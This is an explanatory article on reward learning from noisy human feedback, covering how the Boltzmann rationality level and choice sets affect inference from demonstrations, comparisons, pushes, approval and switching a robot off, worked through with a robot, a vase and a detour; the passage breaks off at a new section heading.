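# Modeling human rationality separately for each type of feedback in reward learning

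## Learning a penalty from noisy human choices

In reward learning, a robot or other software agent estimates from human behaviour how people want it to act. The behaviour can be a demonstration of the task, a choice between two motions, a push on the robot's arm, a word of approval, or a press of the off switch. All of these are noisy signs of what the person wants, because people slip, misjudge distances and struggle with the controls. A method that learns from them therefore needs a model of how people behave. Most methods assume that people tend to pick better options over worse ones, and that a single number, the rationality level, sets how strong that tendency is. Whether one number works for every kind of feedback matters to anyone who builds such a system.

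### States, trajectories and rewards

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each moment the world is in some *state*, which includes where the robot stands, what it carries, and whether the vase on the floor is whole. The robot takes an *action*, such as stepping left, and the world moves to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. A *trajectory*, written $\xi$, is the resulting sequence of states and actions. A *reward function* $r$ scores each trajectory, with higher scores for behaviour that people want more, and the robot plans to maximise its expected score.

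Much of the literature assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of *features*, which are measurable properties of the trajectory:

$$r(\xi) = \theta_1\Phi_1(\xi) + \theta_2\Phi_2(\xi) + \dots$$

Here $\Phi_k(\xi)$ is the total amount of feature $k$ along the trajectory and $\theta_k$ is its weight. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied this form to the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each route by 22 features, including the miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns, and learned a weight for each. The designer supplies the features and the robot learns only the weights. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) state this assumption explicitly in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*. If the designer omits a feature that people care about, the robot cannot learn a weight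 for it from any amount of feedback.

Often the designer already has a reward for the task and lacks only a description of the harm that the robot might do on the way. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, define negative side effects as immediate, undesired and unmodelled effects of a robot's actions on its surroundings. Their example is an indoor robot that takes the shortest way to its goal and breaks a vase, because nothing in its reward function counts against breaking vases. The remedy is to keep the task reward and learn a *penalty*, the negative part of the reward that covers the harm the task reward leaves out:

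$$r(\xi) = r_{\text{task}}(\xi) - \text{penalty}(\xi).$$

Anand and Saisubramanian also put a tunable weight on each of the two terms, so a designer can decide how much task performance to give up for safety.

### A vase and a detour

Suppose the robot loses 1 unit of reward for each step. The short path to the goal takes $n$ steps and breaks a vase, which adds an unknown penalty $w$. A detour avoids the vase but takes $d$ extra steps. The short path has reward $-n-w$ and the detour has reward $-n-d$, so the detour is better by $w-d$. A robot given the value of $w$ would take the detour whenever $w$ exceeded $d$.

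The robot does not know $w$, but it can watch a person choose between the two routes. The usual model makes the probability of the detour

$$P(\text{detour}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\beta(w-d))},$$

where $\beta$ is the *rationality level*. At $\beta=0$ the person picks at random. As $\beta$ grows, the person picks the better route more and more reliably, and at infinite $\beta$ never errs. For a penalty of 6 and a detour of 4 extra steps, the person takes the detour 55% of the time at $\beta=0.1$ and 88% of the time at $\beta=1$. Large mistakes are rarer than small ones, and when $w=d$ the choice is a coin toss at any finite $\beta$.

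The formula contains $\beta$ only as a multiplier of reward, so doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A value of $\beta$ is therefore meaningful only when the scale of the reward is fixed. In this example, the reward of $-1$ per step fixes that scale.

### Feedback as a reward-rational choice

Learning from someone's choice of route is an easy case because the robot could take either route itself. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extends the same approach to many other kinds of human signal, treating each as an approximately reward-maximising choice from a set of options. The method requires the designer to supply two things.

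The first is the *choice set* $\mathcal{C}$, the options the person chose from. When a robot shows someone two trajectories and asks for the better one, the set is explicit and has two members. When someone demonstrates a task, nobody lists the alternatives, and the designer assumes that the person chose implicitly among all the trajectories they could have shown. Jeon and colleagues point out that an implicit set lets the robot benefit from the person's search through options no one could list, but that the designer may guess the set wrongly and so infer the wrong reward. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) also raises a computational objection, that treating demonstrations literally requires a very large and possibly infinite choice set.

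The second is the *grounding* $\psi$, a rule that turns each option into robot behaviour. Rewards apply to trajectories, so a sentence such as "do not go over the water" can't be scored directly. A grounding can map the sentence to all the trajectories that stay off the water, and the sentence can then be scored by their average reward. In demonstrations and comparisons, the options are already trajectories, so the grounding leaves them unchanged.

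With both in hand, the probability that the person picks option $c^*$ follows the Boltzmann model:

$$P(c^*\mid r,\mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\psi(c^*)}[r(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\big)}.$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ accounts for options that can ground to several possible trajectories. If each option grounds to exactly one, the expectation reduces to $r(\psi(c))$. With two options, the short path and the detour, the formula becomes the vase formula.

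The robot then runs the model backwards. It starts from a *prior* $P(r)$, its probabilities over reward functions before any feedback, and Bayes' rule gives the *posterior*, its probabilities afterwards:

$$P(r\mid c^*) = \frac{P(c^*\mid r,\mathcal{C})\,P(r)}{\sum_{r'}P(c^*\mid r',\mathcal{C})\,P(r')}.$$

Say the detour costs 4 extra steps, and the robot thinks it equally likely that the penalty is 6 or 1. It sees the person take the detour once. How far its opinion moves depends on the $\beta$ it assumes:

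| Assumed $\beta$ | P(detour) if $w=6$ | P(detour) if $w=1$ | Posterior probability of $w=6$ | Mean penalty | Robot's route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.50 | short path |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 3.82 | short path |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 5.74 | detour |
| infinite | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6.00 | detour |

So $\beta$ determines how much each observed human choice shifts the robot's belief. At $\beta=0.1$, the robot would need to see twelve detours to become as sure as it would after one detour at $\beta=1$.

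The last column assumes that the robot plans with the mean of its posterior. Ramachandran and Amir proved in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) that this minimizes the average loss. For any fixed policy, the expected score is linear in the reward, so the plan that is best for the mean reward is also best on average over the posterior. The loss is called *regret*, and it is the true reward that the robot gives up by acting on the learned reward instead of the true one. If the true penalty is 6 and the robot takes the short path, it loses 6 when the detour would have lost it 4, so its regret is 2. If the true penalty is 1 and it takes the detour, its regret is 3. An error in the estimated penalty that leaves the route unchanged causes no regret here, though the same error may cause regret in another room with a longer or shorter detour.

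The sum in Bayes' rule is easy to compute with two candidate penalties but hard in realistic problems. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) calls the exact calculation doubly intractable because it runs over all the feedback the person could have given and over all reward functions. Small experiments avoid this by using a finite list of candidate reward functions. Larger systems approximate the posterior or use the single reward function that makes the observed choices most probable.

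As $\beta$ goes to infinity the probabilities drop out and each choice becomes a hard constraint:

$$r(\psi(c^*)) \ge r(\psi(c))\quad\text{for every } c\in\mathcal{C}.$$

If the robot assumes that the person never errs, a detour of 4 extra steps proves that $w\ge4$. Such constraints are easy to compute with, and early methods used them, but they can contradict each other. If the same person later takes the short path when a detour would have added only 3 steps, then $w\le3$, and no penalty fits both observations. A finite $\beta$ lets the robot attribute one of the choices to error. Constraints can also fail to rule out enough rewards. Ziebart and colleagues note that a reward of zero everywhere makes any demonstration optimal, and so satisfies every constraint that a demonstration could impose.

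### Why the probability is exponential in reward

Many other formulas would make better options more likely. Jeon and colleagues defend this one with an argument about a person who *satisfices*, Herbert Simon's word for settling on an option that is good enough. Write $r(c)$ for the reward of option $c$ after grounding, and suppose that the modeller knows only one thing about the person, that on average they fall short of the best option by an amount $\varepsilon$:

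$$\sum_c p(c)\,r(c) = \max_c r(c) - \varepsilon.$$

With three or more options, many distributions $p$ usually meet this condition. The principle of maximum entropy recommends the one with the greatest entropy $H=-\sum_c p(c)\log p(c)$, which is the most spread out and so builds in no further assumption about the person. To find it, attach a multiplier $\beta$ to the condition above and a multiplier $\lambda$ to the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1, and set the derivative with respect to each $p(c)$ to zero:

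$$-\log p(c) - 1 + \beta\, r(c) + \lambda = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p(c)\propto \exp(\beta\, r(c)).$$

This is the Boltzmann model, and the rationality level $\beta$ is the multiplier on the shortfall condition. Expected reward increases with $\beta$ at a rate equal to the variance of the reward, so each shortfall corresponds to exactly one $\beta$. If there is no shortfall, $\beta$ is infinite. If the person does as well as someone choosing at random, $\beta=0$. If they do worse than random, $\beta$ is negative, down to negative infinity for a person who always picks the worst option and so falls short by the whole gap between best and worst.

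In the vase example, with a penalty of 6 and a detour of 4, a person at $\beta=1$ loses 0.24 steps per choice on average, and a person at $\beta=0.1$ loses 0.90. If the penalty is 14 instead, the detour is better by 10 steps rather than 2, and the same average loss of 0.24 corresponds to $\beta=0.37$. The derivation therefore yields a rationality level for a given person facing a given choice, and gives no reason to expect the same level when the options change. It also only supports what a modeller may fairly assume, and data are needed to test whether people really choose this way.

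The formula is much older than reward learning. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, trace the two-option form to Ernst Zermelo's 1928 work on chess. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In the Bradley–Terry model, each item has a positive strength $\pi$, and item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $\pi_i/(\pi_i+\pi_j)$. Setting $\pi=\exp(\beta r)$ gives the Boltzmann model for a pair. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the version for larger sets from the axiom that the relative odds of two options do not depend on which other options are available.

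Under Luce's axiom, the way a designer lists the options affects what the robot infers. If the room has two detours of equal length that pass the vase on different sides, the model counts them as separate options. At $\beta=1$, this raises the predicted chance that the person spares the vase from 88% to 94%, although the person's wishes and skill haven't changed.

Another way to derive the formula is to assume that the person judges each option's value with some random error and picks whichever seems best. This gives the Bradley–Terry model if the errors follow an extreme-value distribution, and an alternative called the Thurstone–Mosteller model if they follow a normal distribution. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually fit data almost equally well, which suggests that the exact shape of the curve doesn't matter much for pairwise comparisons.

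Two papers brought the exponential form into inverse reinforcement learning, which learns rewards from demonstrations. Ramachandran and Amir made the probability of each demonstrated action exponential in the best total reward obtainable after it, multiplied by a parameter for the modeller's confidence in the expert, which is equivalent to $\beta$. A year later, Ziebart and colleagues used the maximum-entropy principle to derive an exponential distribution over whole paths, with no $\beta$ in the formula.

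### One constant for every kind of feedback

Leaving $\beta$ out is equivalent to setting it to 1. This did little harm for Ziebart and colleagues because they had one kind of data and their weights were free to grow or shrink, so noisier drivers would have produced smaller weights. The weights can't adjust for noise this way when something else fixes the scale of the reward, as the step cost does in the vase example. They also can't when two kinds of feedback inform the same reward function, because one overall scale cannot account for two different amounts of noise.

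Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that earlier work mostly either omitted $\beta$ or fixed it at one value for all feedback types, often by rule of thumb. A shared value isn't mathematically necessary. Jeon and colleagues gave each signal its own $\beta_i$ in their likelihood for several signals, though Ghosal and colleagues count that paper among those that used a fixed value in practice. Using a single fixed $\beta$ is still common in 2026. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, describe a fixed constant as typical when people train language models on human comparisons, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) states its general choice model with a single $\beta$.

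A single rationality level probably does not suit every type of feedback. To demonstrate a motion on a robot arm, a person has to steer many joints at once, and Bıyık and colleagues cite several studies in which people found this too difficult. Habits also affect demonstrations. In one study they cite, people wanted an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drove themselves. To compare two finished motions, a person only has to watch them and choose one. That choice carries at most one bit of information, but it does not depend on the person's dexterity. If someone's demonstrations have a rationality level of 0.1 and their comparisons a level of 1, a robot that applies the same constant to both will misinterpret at least one of them.

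## Writing a choice model for each kind of feedback

A designer who wants a separate rationality level for each kind of feedback first needs a separate formula for each kind, since $\beta$ has no meaning apart from the options and rewards in the formula. In the procedure of Jeon and colleagues, the designer lists the options, grounds them in robot behaviour and applies the Boltzmann model. The last step is mechanical, so nearly all the judgement is in defining the choice set and the grounding.

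The examples below use the vase again. The true penalty is 6, the detour adds 4 steps, $\beta=1$ unless stated otherwise, and the robot initially considers penalties of 6 and 1 equally likely.

### Demonstrations

The direct way to model a demonstration is as one choice from the set $\Xi$ of whole trajectories that the person could have shown:

$$P(\xi_D\mid r)=\frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\xi_D))}{\sum_{\xi\in\Xi}\exp(\beta\, r(\xi))}.$$

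This works when each action has only one possible result. Ghosal and colleagues point out that when chance affects the results, a person can't choose a trajectory in advance. The person picks an action, sees where it leads, and picks again.

Suppose the person can also try to squeeze the robot past the vase on the short path, where it has a one-in-ten chance of skidding into the vase. The person tries this and the vase breaks. The whole-trajectory model treats this as choosing a broken vase over a clean pass and a detour. That choice is 109 times more probable if the penalty is 1 than if it is 6, so the robot becomes almost certain that vases hardly matter. But the person's decision was good even at a penalty of 6, because the average penalty from a one-in-ten risk is 0.6, far less than the 4 steps of the detour. If the robot instead models the choice of action, trying to squeeze past has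 a probability of 97% under the high penalty and 98% under the low one, so the robot correctly learns almost nothing about the penalty from the accident.

The action-by-action model gives each action a *Q-value*, the expected total reward from taking that action and carrying on from there. The probability of a demonstration is a product over its steps:

$$P(\xi_D\mid r)=\prod_t \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s_t,a_t))}{\sum_b \exp(\beta\, Q(s_t,b))}.$$

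The designer still has to decide what "carrying on" means. *Soft* Q-values, which Ghosal and colleagues use, satisfy

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}[V(s')],\qquad V(s)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_a\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a)).$$

With this choice and no discounting of later rewards, the product equals the whole-trajectory formula exactly in any world without chance. Soft Q-values therefore extend the first model to random worlds. (Ghosal and colleagues print a version of $V$ without the factor $1/\beta$, which agrees with this one only at $\beta=1$.)

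The alternative is to replace $V(s)$ with the value of the best action, as Ramachandran and Amir did in 2007 and Baur and colleagues still do in 2026. The two versions differ when a room contains duplicate routes. Suppose two equally long detours share a first step and then split around a pillar. With soft Q-values, the chance that the person starts a detour rises from 88% to 94%, as it does in the whole-trajectory model. With optimal Q-values it stays at 88%, which seems more sensible here. Neither version accounts for people who foresee their own slips. In both, a clumsy driver who takes the detour because they don't trust themselves near the vase appears to be making a mistake.

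### Comparisons of whole routes and of short clips

A comparison needs the least modelling because the formula from the vase example applies unchanged. If the reward is linear and the person never errs, each answer rules out half of the possible weight vectors, as Jeon and colleagues illustrate. Features that have the same value in both trajectories cancel out, so comparing two routes that both reach the goal gives no information about how much the goal is worth.

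Choice models are harder to write when the robot shows short clips instead of complete routes. Clips are quicker to judge, but they cut off consequences. Suppose the short path takes 10 steps and the vase stands just beyond the third. One clip shows the robot walking 3 steps towards the vase, and the other shows its first 3 steps on the detour. Each clip has a reward of $-3$, so a model based on summed reward predicts that people are equally likely to choose either one, whatever the penalty for hitting the vase. Most people would object to the first clip because they can see that the robot is about to hit the vase.

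Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge a clip by how far its decisions fall short of the best ones. They call this the clip's regret. It is a property of what the person watched, unlike the robot's regret over a badly learned reward, so "shortfall" is a safer word for it here:

$$\text{shortfall}(\sigma)=\sum_t \big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

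$V^*$ is the best expected reward obtainable from a state, and $Q^*$ is the best expected reward after taking a given action there. In a world without chance, the sum reduces to $V^*$ at the start of the clip, minus the clip's own reward, minus $V^*$ at its end. The best plan from the start has a reward of $-14$. The first clip has a reward of $-3$ and ends where the best continuation has a reward of $-13$ (7 steps and the vase), so it falls short of the best plan by 2. The detour clip also has a reward of $-3$ but ends 11 steps from the goal, so it falls short by 0. The model predicts that people prefer the detour clip 88% of the time. If the penalty were 1, it would predict 5%. These probabilities are the same as for the complete routes, so the robot loses no information by showing clips, provided that people judge them this way.

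Knox and colleagues tested this with 1,812 judgements from 50 people, who first learned a delivery game with rewards shown as dollar amounts, then compared short clips of a van moving around a map. The researchers measured each model's cross-entropy loss, the average negative log probability it assigns to people's answers. The loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for shortfall, which correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the actual answer. Shortfall predicts people better, but both models leave a lot of noise. The researchers first fitted a reward scale to each model, which amounts to fitting $\beta$, so the gap does not come from a badly chosen noise level. Rewards learned with the shortfall model also produced near-optimal behaviour more often when the sets of answers were small. With large sets, both models led to near-optimal behaviour.

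Knox and colleagues also show that summed reward can leave the learned reward ambiguous. Adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length, but it can turn a task of reaching the goal quickly into one of avoiding the goal forever. A designer who fixes the step cost and learns only a penalty, as in the vase example, avoids this ambiguity but still faces the problem of the approaching vase.

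The shortfall model assumes that people can recognise the best course of action. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, object that people may not know it. In their model, people judge a clip by its reward plus a noisy guess at how well the robot they are watching will do from the last step onwards. This requires less knowledge, since someone can foresee that the robot will hit the vase without knowing the best way round. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids the issue by comparing complete trajectories. When both trajectories have the same start, run to the end of the task and involve no chance, the shortfall and summed-reward models make identical predictions. However, an answer about a long trajectory doesn't show which part of it the person disliked.

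When outcomes depend on chance, the shortfall model has two versions, one that judges the decision and one that judges the outcome. If the robot squeezes past the vase at a one-in-ten risk and skids, its decision was still the best available, so its shortfall is 0. Judged by its outcome, the clip is 5.4 worse than expected. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate models and finds that designers can partly control how people judge. Showing people each clip's summed reward or its shortfall moved their answers towards the corresponding model, as did training them to calculate one or the other. However, when people trained in one game then judged clips from an unfamiliar one, only the training in summed reward carried over. The researchers suspect that learning both the shortfall calculation and a new game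 tired people out. Rewording the question helped in some settings but not in others. A designer should therefore choose the question and the model together, because "which path do you prefer?" and "which path shows better decisions?" can require different likelihoods.

### Pushes and improved trajectories

Suppose the person puts a hand on a moving robot arm and pushes it aside. The options are all the pushes they could have given at that moment, including none. A push $\Delta q$ displaces the robot at a single time $t$, and its grounding has to be a complete trajectory. Jeon and colleagues take the trajectory closest to the robot's original plan $\xi_R$ that passes through the displaced point and keeps the same ends:

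$$\psi(\Delta q)=\arg\min_\xi\,(\xi-\xi_R)^\top A\,(\xi-\xi_R)\quad\text{with}\quad \xi(t)=\xi_R(t)+\Delta q.$$

The matrix $A$ determines what "closest" means. Take a path with five points and a push of 10 cm at the third. If $A$ is the identity matrix, the cheapest change moves the third point alone, and the displacements are 0, 0, 10, 0, 0. That is a jagged spike, which the person surely did not intend. If $A$ penalises differences in displacement between neighbouring points, the result is 0, 5, 10, 5, 0. The push now spreads along the path, and the robot can score a plausible motion that clears the vase on the way in and on the way out. The probability of the push is then

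$$P(\Delta q\mid r)=\frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\psi(\Delta q)))}{\sum_{\Delta q'}\exp(\beta\, r(\psi(\Delta q')))}.$$

The sum covers every possible push, so the size of the chosen push matters. A person who pushes the arm 10 cm has rejected a 5 cm push, which might have left the arm too near the vase, and a 20 cm push, which would have lengthened the motion.

An *improvement* is a simpler signal. The person supplies a better trajectory, and the choice set contains only that trajectory and the robot's original, so the likelihood is the same as for a comparison. A robot that interprets the 10 cm push this way learns that 10 cm is better than 0 cm, but learns nothing about 5 cm or 20 cm. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* calls this kind of comparison a "correction", so papers that report a rationality level for corrections may be using different formulas.

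### What the timing of a correction adds

Both models of a correction start when the person touches the robot, but the person was already watching and choosing at each moment to let it continue. Two papers from 2026 try to use that choice. Both use data from the same 120 people, who supervised a robot arm as it put blocks into matching holes and could grab the arm at any time.

In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) trained neural networks to predict whether and when people would step in to correct a robot. A network given seven features of the robot's motion, such as how directly it headed for the goal and how steady its direction was, predicted interventions better than one given only a Boltzmann measure of the path's efficiency. Efficiency did help predict the later corrections, so the Boltzmann account is incomplete rather than wrong. People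 also seem to react to motion that looks odd, and a robot that treats every intervention as evidence about reward will sometimes learn a penalty for behaviour that merely surprised someone.

Timing helped a robot guess where the person wanted the block when the robot had only the grab position and the initial direction to go on. But timing made that guess worse when the analysis included corrections from the last tenth of the motion. It added nothing once the robot knew where the person let go, because people usually let go very close to the goal. Timing is therefore most useful when the robot reacts before the correction has finished.

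Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, turn 876 of these corrections into comparisons. After the intervention, each point on the corrected path ranks above the matching point on the robot's plan. Before the intervention, each moment ranks above the next, assuming the robot's behaviour kept getting worse until the person stepped in. The comparisons from after the intervention were very good at identifying the goal. Matching the paths point by point gave a KL divergence of 0.07 between the guessed and true distributions (0 is a perfect match), against 0.70 for one comparison between the two whole stretches. The comparisons from before the intervention were best at forecasting how soon a person would step in, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds. A model with a separate value function for each set of comparisons did well on both tasks,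 including with people absent from the training data.

A value that falls before contact is attractive for learning a penalty because it lets the robot learn that approaching the vase was already bad. But neither paper used its learned values to plan a robot's motion, so we don't yet know whether timing yields a better penalty. Wang and Fitzgerald also gave all their comparisons the same noise level, although a comparison inferred from someone's silence is probably less reliable than one inferred from their push.

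### Approval, disapproval and ratings

The tempting way to read approval is as a number, $+1$ for good behaviour and $-1$ for bad, which the robot then maximises. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people instead rewarded and punished a robot according to how it did relative to their expectations. They therefore ground approval in the trajectory the robot took, $\xi_R$, and disapproval in the trajectory that the person expected, $\xi_{\text{exp}}$:

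$$P(\text{approve}\mid r)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\beta\,(r(\xi_R)-r(\xi_{\text{exp}}))\big)}.$$

If the robot breaks the vase, a person who expected the detour approves 12% of the time. A person who expected the robot to break the vase approves 50% of the time, and their answer carries no information about the penalty. Two people with the same wishes can therefore give different feedback on the same behaviour. The formula also implies that a robot that does exactly what the person expected gets approval only half the time, even if its behaviour was perfect. Nobody observes $\xi_{\text{exp}}$, so the designer has to guess it or average over several guesses.

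Ratings on a scale are a graded form of approval. Baur and colleagues model them with an *ordered logit*, in which cutpoints $\tau_1<\tau_2<\dots$ divide the reward scale into bands and noise can tip a trajectory into a neighbouring band:

$$P(\text{rating at most }k)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(r(\xi)-\tau_k)}.$$

Subtracting the value for $k-1$ from the value for $k$ gives the probability of a rating of exactly $k$, where the value is 0 below the lowest rating and 1 at the highest. The bands can have different widths, because people may need a much larger increase in reward to move from 4 to 5 than from 3 to 4. With two ratings, there is a single cutpoint, and the formula matches the one for approval at $\beta=1$, with the cutpoint replacing the reward of the expected trajectory. The published formula contains no $\beta$, but a designer who wants a separate rationality level for ratings can multiply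 the difference $r(\xi)-\tau_k$ by $\beta$.

### Three less direct signals

The same procedure applies to signals that hardly look like choices. The table follows the choice sets and groundings of Jeon and colleagues and adds the vase.

| Signal | Options | Grounding | In the room with the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Every instruction the person might have given | All trajectories that fit the instruction, equally weighted | "Spare the vase" has the average reward of all routes that leave it whole |
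| Proxy reward | Every reward function the designer might have written | What the robot does under that reward in the training rooms | A reward written for rooms without vases is no evidence about the penalty |
| State of the world as found | Every state the world might have been in | All past human behaviour that would have led to that state | A whole vase in a busy corridor suggests that people walk around it |

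Listing the alternatives matters most for language. Standing still is consistent with "spare the vase", but a person who wanted the robot to stand still would have said so. The robot can infer this without a special rule because the formula divides by the scores of all the other instructions.

### The same beta in small and large choice sets

These choice sets vary enormously in size. A comparison has two options and a demonstration may have millions, and this changes what $\beta$ means. Suppose that one option is ahead of all the others by 1 unit of reward and that the others are equal. With $m$ options in total, the person picks the best with probability

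$$P(\text{best})=\frac{1}{1+(m-1)\,e^{-\beta}}.$$

At $\beta=3$, the person picks the best of 2 options 95% of the time and the best of 100 options 17% of the time. The rate falls even though the person hasn't changed, because each inferior option attracts a small share of the choices and there are now 99 of them. To reach 95% with 100 options, the person would need a $\beta$ of 7.6.

The number of alternatives nearly as good as the best matters more than the total number of options, because poor options are rarely chosen. At $\beta=3$, about 400 options that trail the best by 3 units are together chosen as often as one that trails it by 1. The space of all trajectories usually contains many near-best alternatives, such as the same route with a slight wobble. A similar effect is less obvious in action-by-action models. Someone who picks the better of two actions 95% of the time gets through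 20 steps without an error only 36% of the time.

Two feedback types can therefore have the same $\beta$ but very different error rates, or the reverse. A rationality level depends on the likelihood as well as the person, so a designer who fits $\beta$ with one choice set and grounding should use the same ones when learning the penalty, and should be wary of copying a value from a paper that lists the options differently.

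### When the assumed choice set is wrong

For demonstrations and pushes, the designer's guess at the choice set can be wrong. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, bigger pack beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

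Some errors of this kind are easy to catch because the person does something outside the assumed set, and the robot can then fall back on a safe default. Freedman and colleagues studied the errors that go unnoticed. In four simulated grid worlds with patches of lava, a simulated person gave the best demonstration in their own choice set, and the robot interpreted it using a different set. The researchers compared its behaviour with that of a robot that used the correct set. A negative regret in the table means that the error happened to help.

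| Could the person have shown the best option? | The robot's assumed set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Omits some of the person's options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds options the person lacked | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | 0.00 |
| No | Adds options the person lacked | 0.23 |
| No | Does both | 2.06 |

The errors are mild as long as the best option was open to the person. In that case, swapping the person's real options with the ones the robot assumes turns an error of adding options into one of omitting them, and Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret over both is zero. The errors get worse when the robot assumes the person had a better option than any they really had. They become severe when the robot also leaves out the poor options that the person avoided, because the demonstration can then be the worst option on the robot's list, which leads the robot to infer the opposite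 of the truth. In one example, the person chose the path with slightly less lava out of two bad ones, and the robot concluded that they were seeking lava. The median regret was zero in every row, so the high averages come from a minority of cases with very high regret.

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, suggest assuming a small choice set, which seems to contradict Freedman and colleagues' suggestion to assume a large one. In their example, a person uses a joystick to make a robot arm carry a cup of coffee and can't help spilling most of it. A robot that assumes the person could have kept the cup level concludes that they wanted to spill. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, for a person who always picks their best option, overestimating the choice set can leave the robot certain of the wrong reward, while underestimating it at worst leaves the robot's initial beliefs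 unchanged.

The two sets of advice can be reconciled. Suppose there are two vases on the short path, and the person's controls allow them to break one or both but not to take the detour. If they break one, a robot with the correct choice set raises the probability of the high penalty from 50% to 58%. If the robot assumes that the demonstration was the person's only option, the probability stays at 50%. If it adds the detour to the correct set, the probability falls to 14%, and if it also omits the option of breaking both vases, the probability falls to 11%. Adding a good option that the person lacked causes the harm, and omitting a bad option that they avoided makes it worse. Freedman and colleagues recommend a large set mainly to guard against such omissions, while Jonnavittula and Losey are guarding against such additions.

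Jonnavittula and Losey's method guards against both. It starts from the person's demonstrations and generates alternatives that the person could surely have produced. Some add small random deviations to the path, and others use fewer or steadier joystick commands. Most of these alternatives spill more coffee than the demonstration did, which suggests that the person was trying to keep the cup upright. Ten students tested the method on three tasks with a robot arm. It recovered the intended reward more accurately, and with less regret, than a method that assumed the students could demonstrate anything. The study is small, and the designer still has to tune how different the alternatives should be.

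Waiting for people to reveal their own limits is impractical. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that a person with $\beta=5$ and two possible demonstrations, one good and one bad, has at most a 29% chance of showing the bad one even once in 50 attempts. A designer also can't fix a wrong choice set by adjusting the rationality level. In the coffee example, the robot favours the wrong reward at every $\beta$ above zero, and lowering $\beta$ only makes it less sure.

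## What a robot can infer from being switched off

When a person switches off a robot, the robot can treat this as a choice between halting and carrying on, because the person could have let it continue. The person doesn't explain what was wrong or what the robot should have done instead. Researchers have modelled the choice in three ways, which differ in what the person compares and when.

The examples here use the 10-step short path, on which the robot breaks the vase at the fourth step. Once on this path, the robot cannot get back to the detour. The value of the goal cancels out when two complete routes are compared, but it matters here because a stopped robot never reaches the goal. Suppose the goal is worth 15. The detour then has a total reward of 1. The short path has a total reward of −1 if the penalty for breaking the vase is 6, or 4 if the penalty is 1.

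### Halting in place or carrying on

Jeon and colleagues give the person two options, pressing the switch or doing nothing. Doing nothing grounds to the robot's planned path $\xi_R$. Pressing the switch at time $t$ grounds to $\xi_{\text{halt}}$, in which the robot follows its path up to $t$ and then stands still until the end:

$$P(\text{off}\mid r)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\beta\,(r(\xi_{\text{halt}})-r(\xi_R))\big)}.$$

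Suppose the person presses the switch after the third step and standing still has a reward of zero. The halted path has a reward of −3. At $\beta=1$, the person would stop the robot 12% of the time if the penalty were 6 and 0.1% of the time if it were 1, so one stop raises the probability of the high penalty from 50% to 99%. Stopping is a mistake under both penalties, because the goal is still worth reaching, but it is a much smaller mistake if the penalty is high. If the designer forgets to include the value of the goal, the model predicts that almost everyone would stop the robot whatever the penalty, so the stop leaves the probability at 50%.

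The model also treats a stop as permanent. A person who never errs would stop the robot permanently only if the penalty were at least 8. If they could carry the robot back to the start and send it round the detour, they would stop it even if the penalty were 7. A robot that ignores possible restarts will therefore tend to overestimate the penalty.

### Choosing where to stop

Ghosal and colleagues assume that the person sees the whole plan in advance and picks the point at which the robot should stop. The options are all the stopping times from 0 to $T$, where $T$ means letting the robot finish, and each grounds to the part of the plan completed by then:

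$$P(t\mid \xi_R,r)=\frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\xi_{0:t}))}{\sum_{k=0}^{T}\exp(\beta\, r(\xi_{0:k}))}.$$

If the penalty is 6, the best choice is to stop the robot before it moves, for a reward of 0. If the penalty is 1, the best choice is to let it finish. A stop after the third step, or at any earlier point, raises the probability of the high penalty to 97%, because the steps before the vase reduce the reward by the same amount under both penalties. This model suits an interface that displays the robot's plan, because someone who can't see where the robot is heading can't compare the stopping times.

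### A chance of stopping that grows with regret

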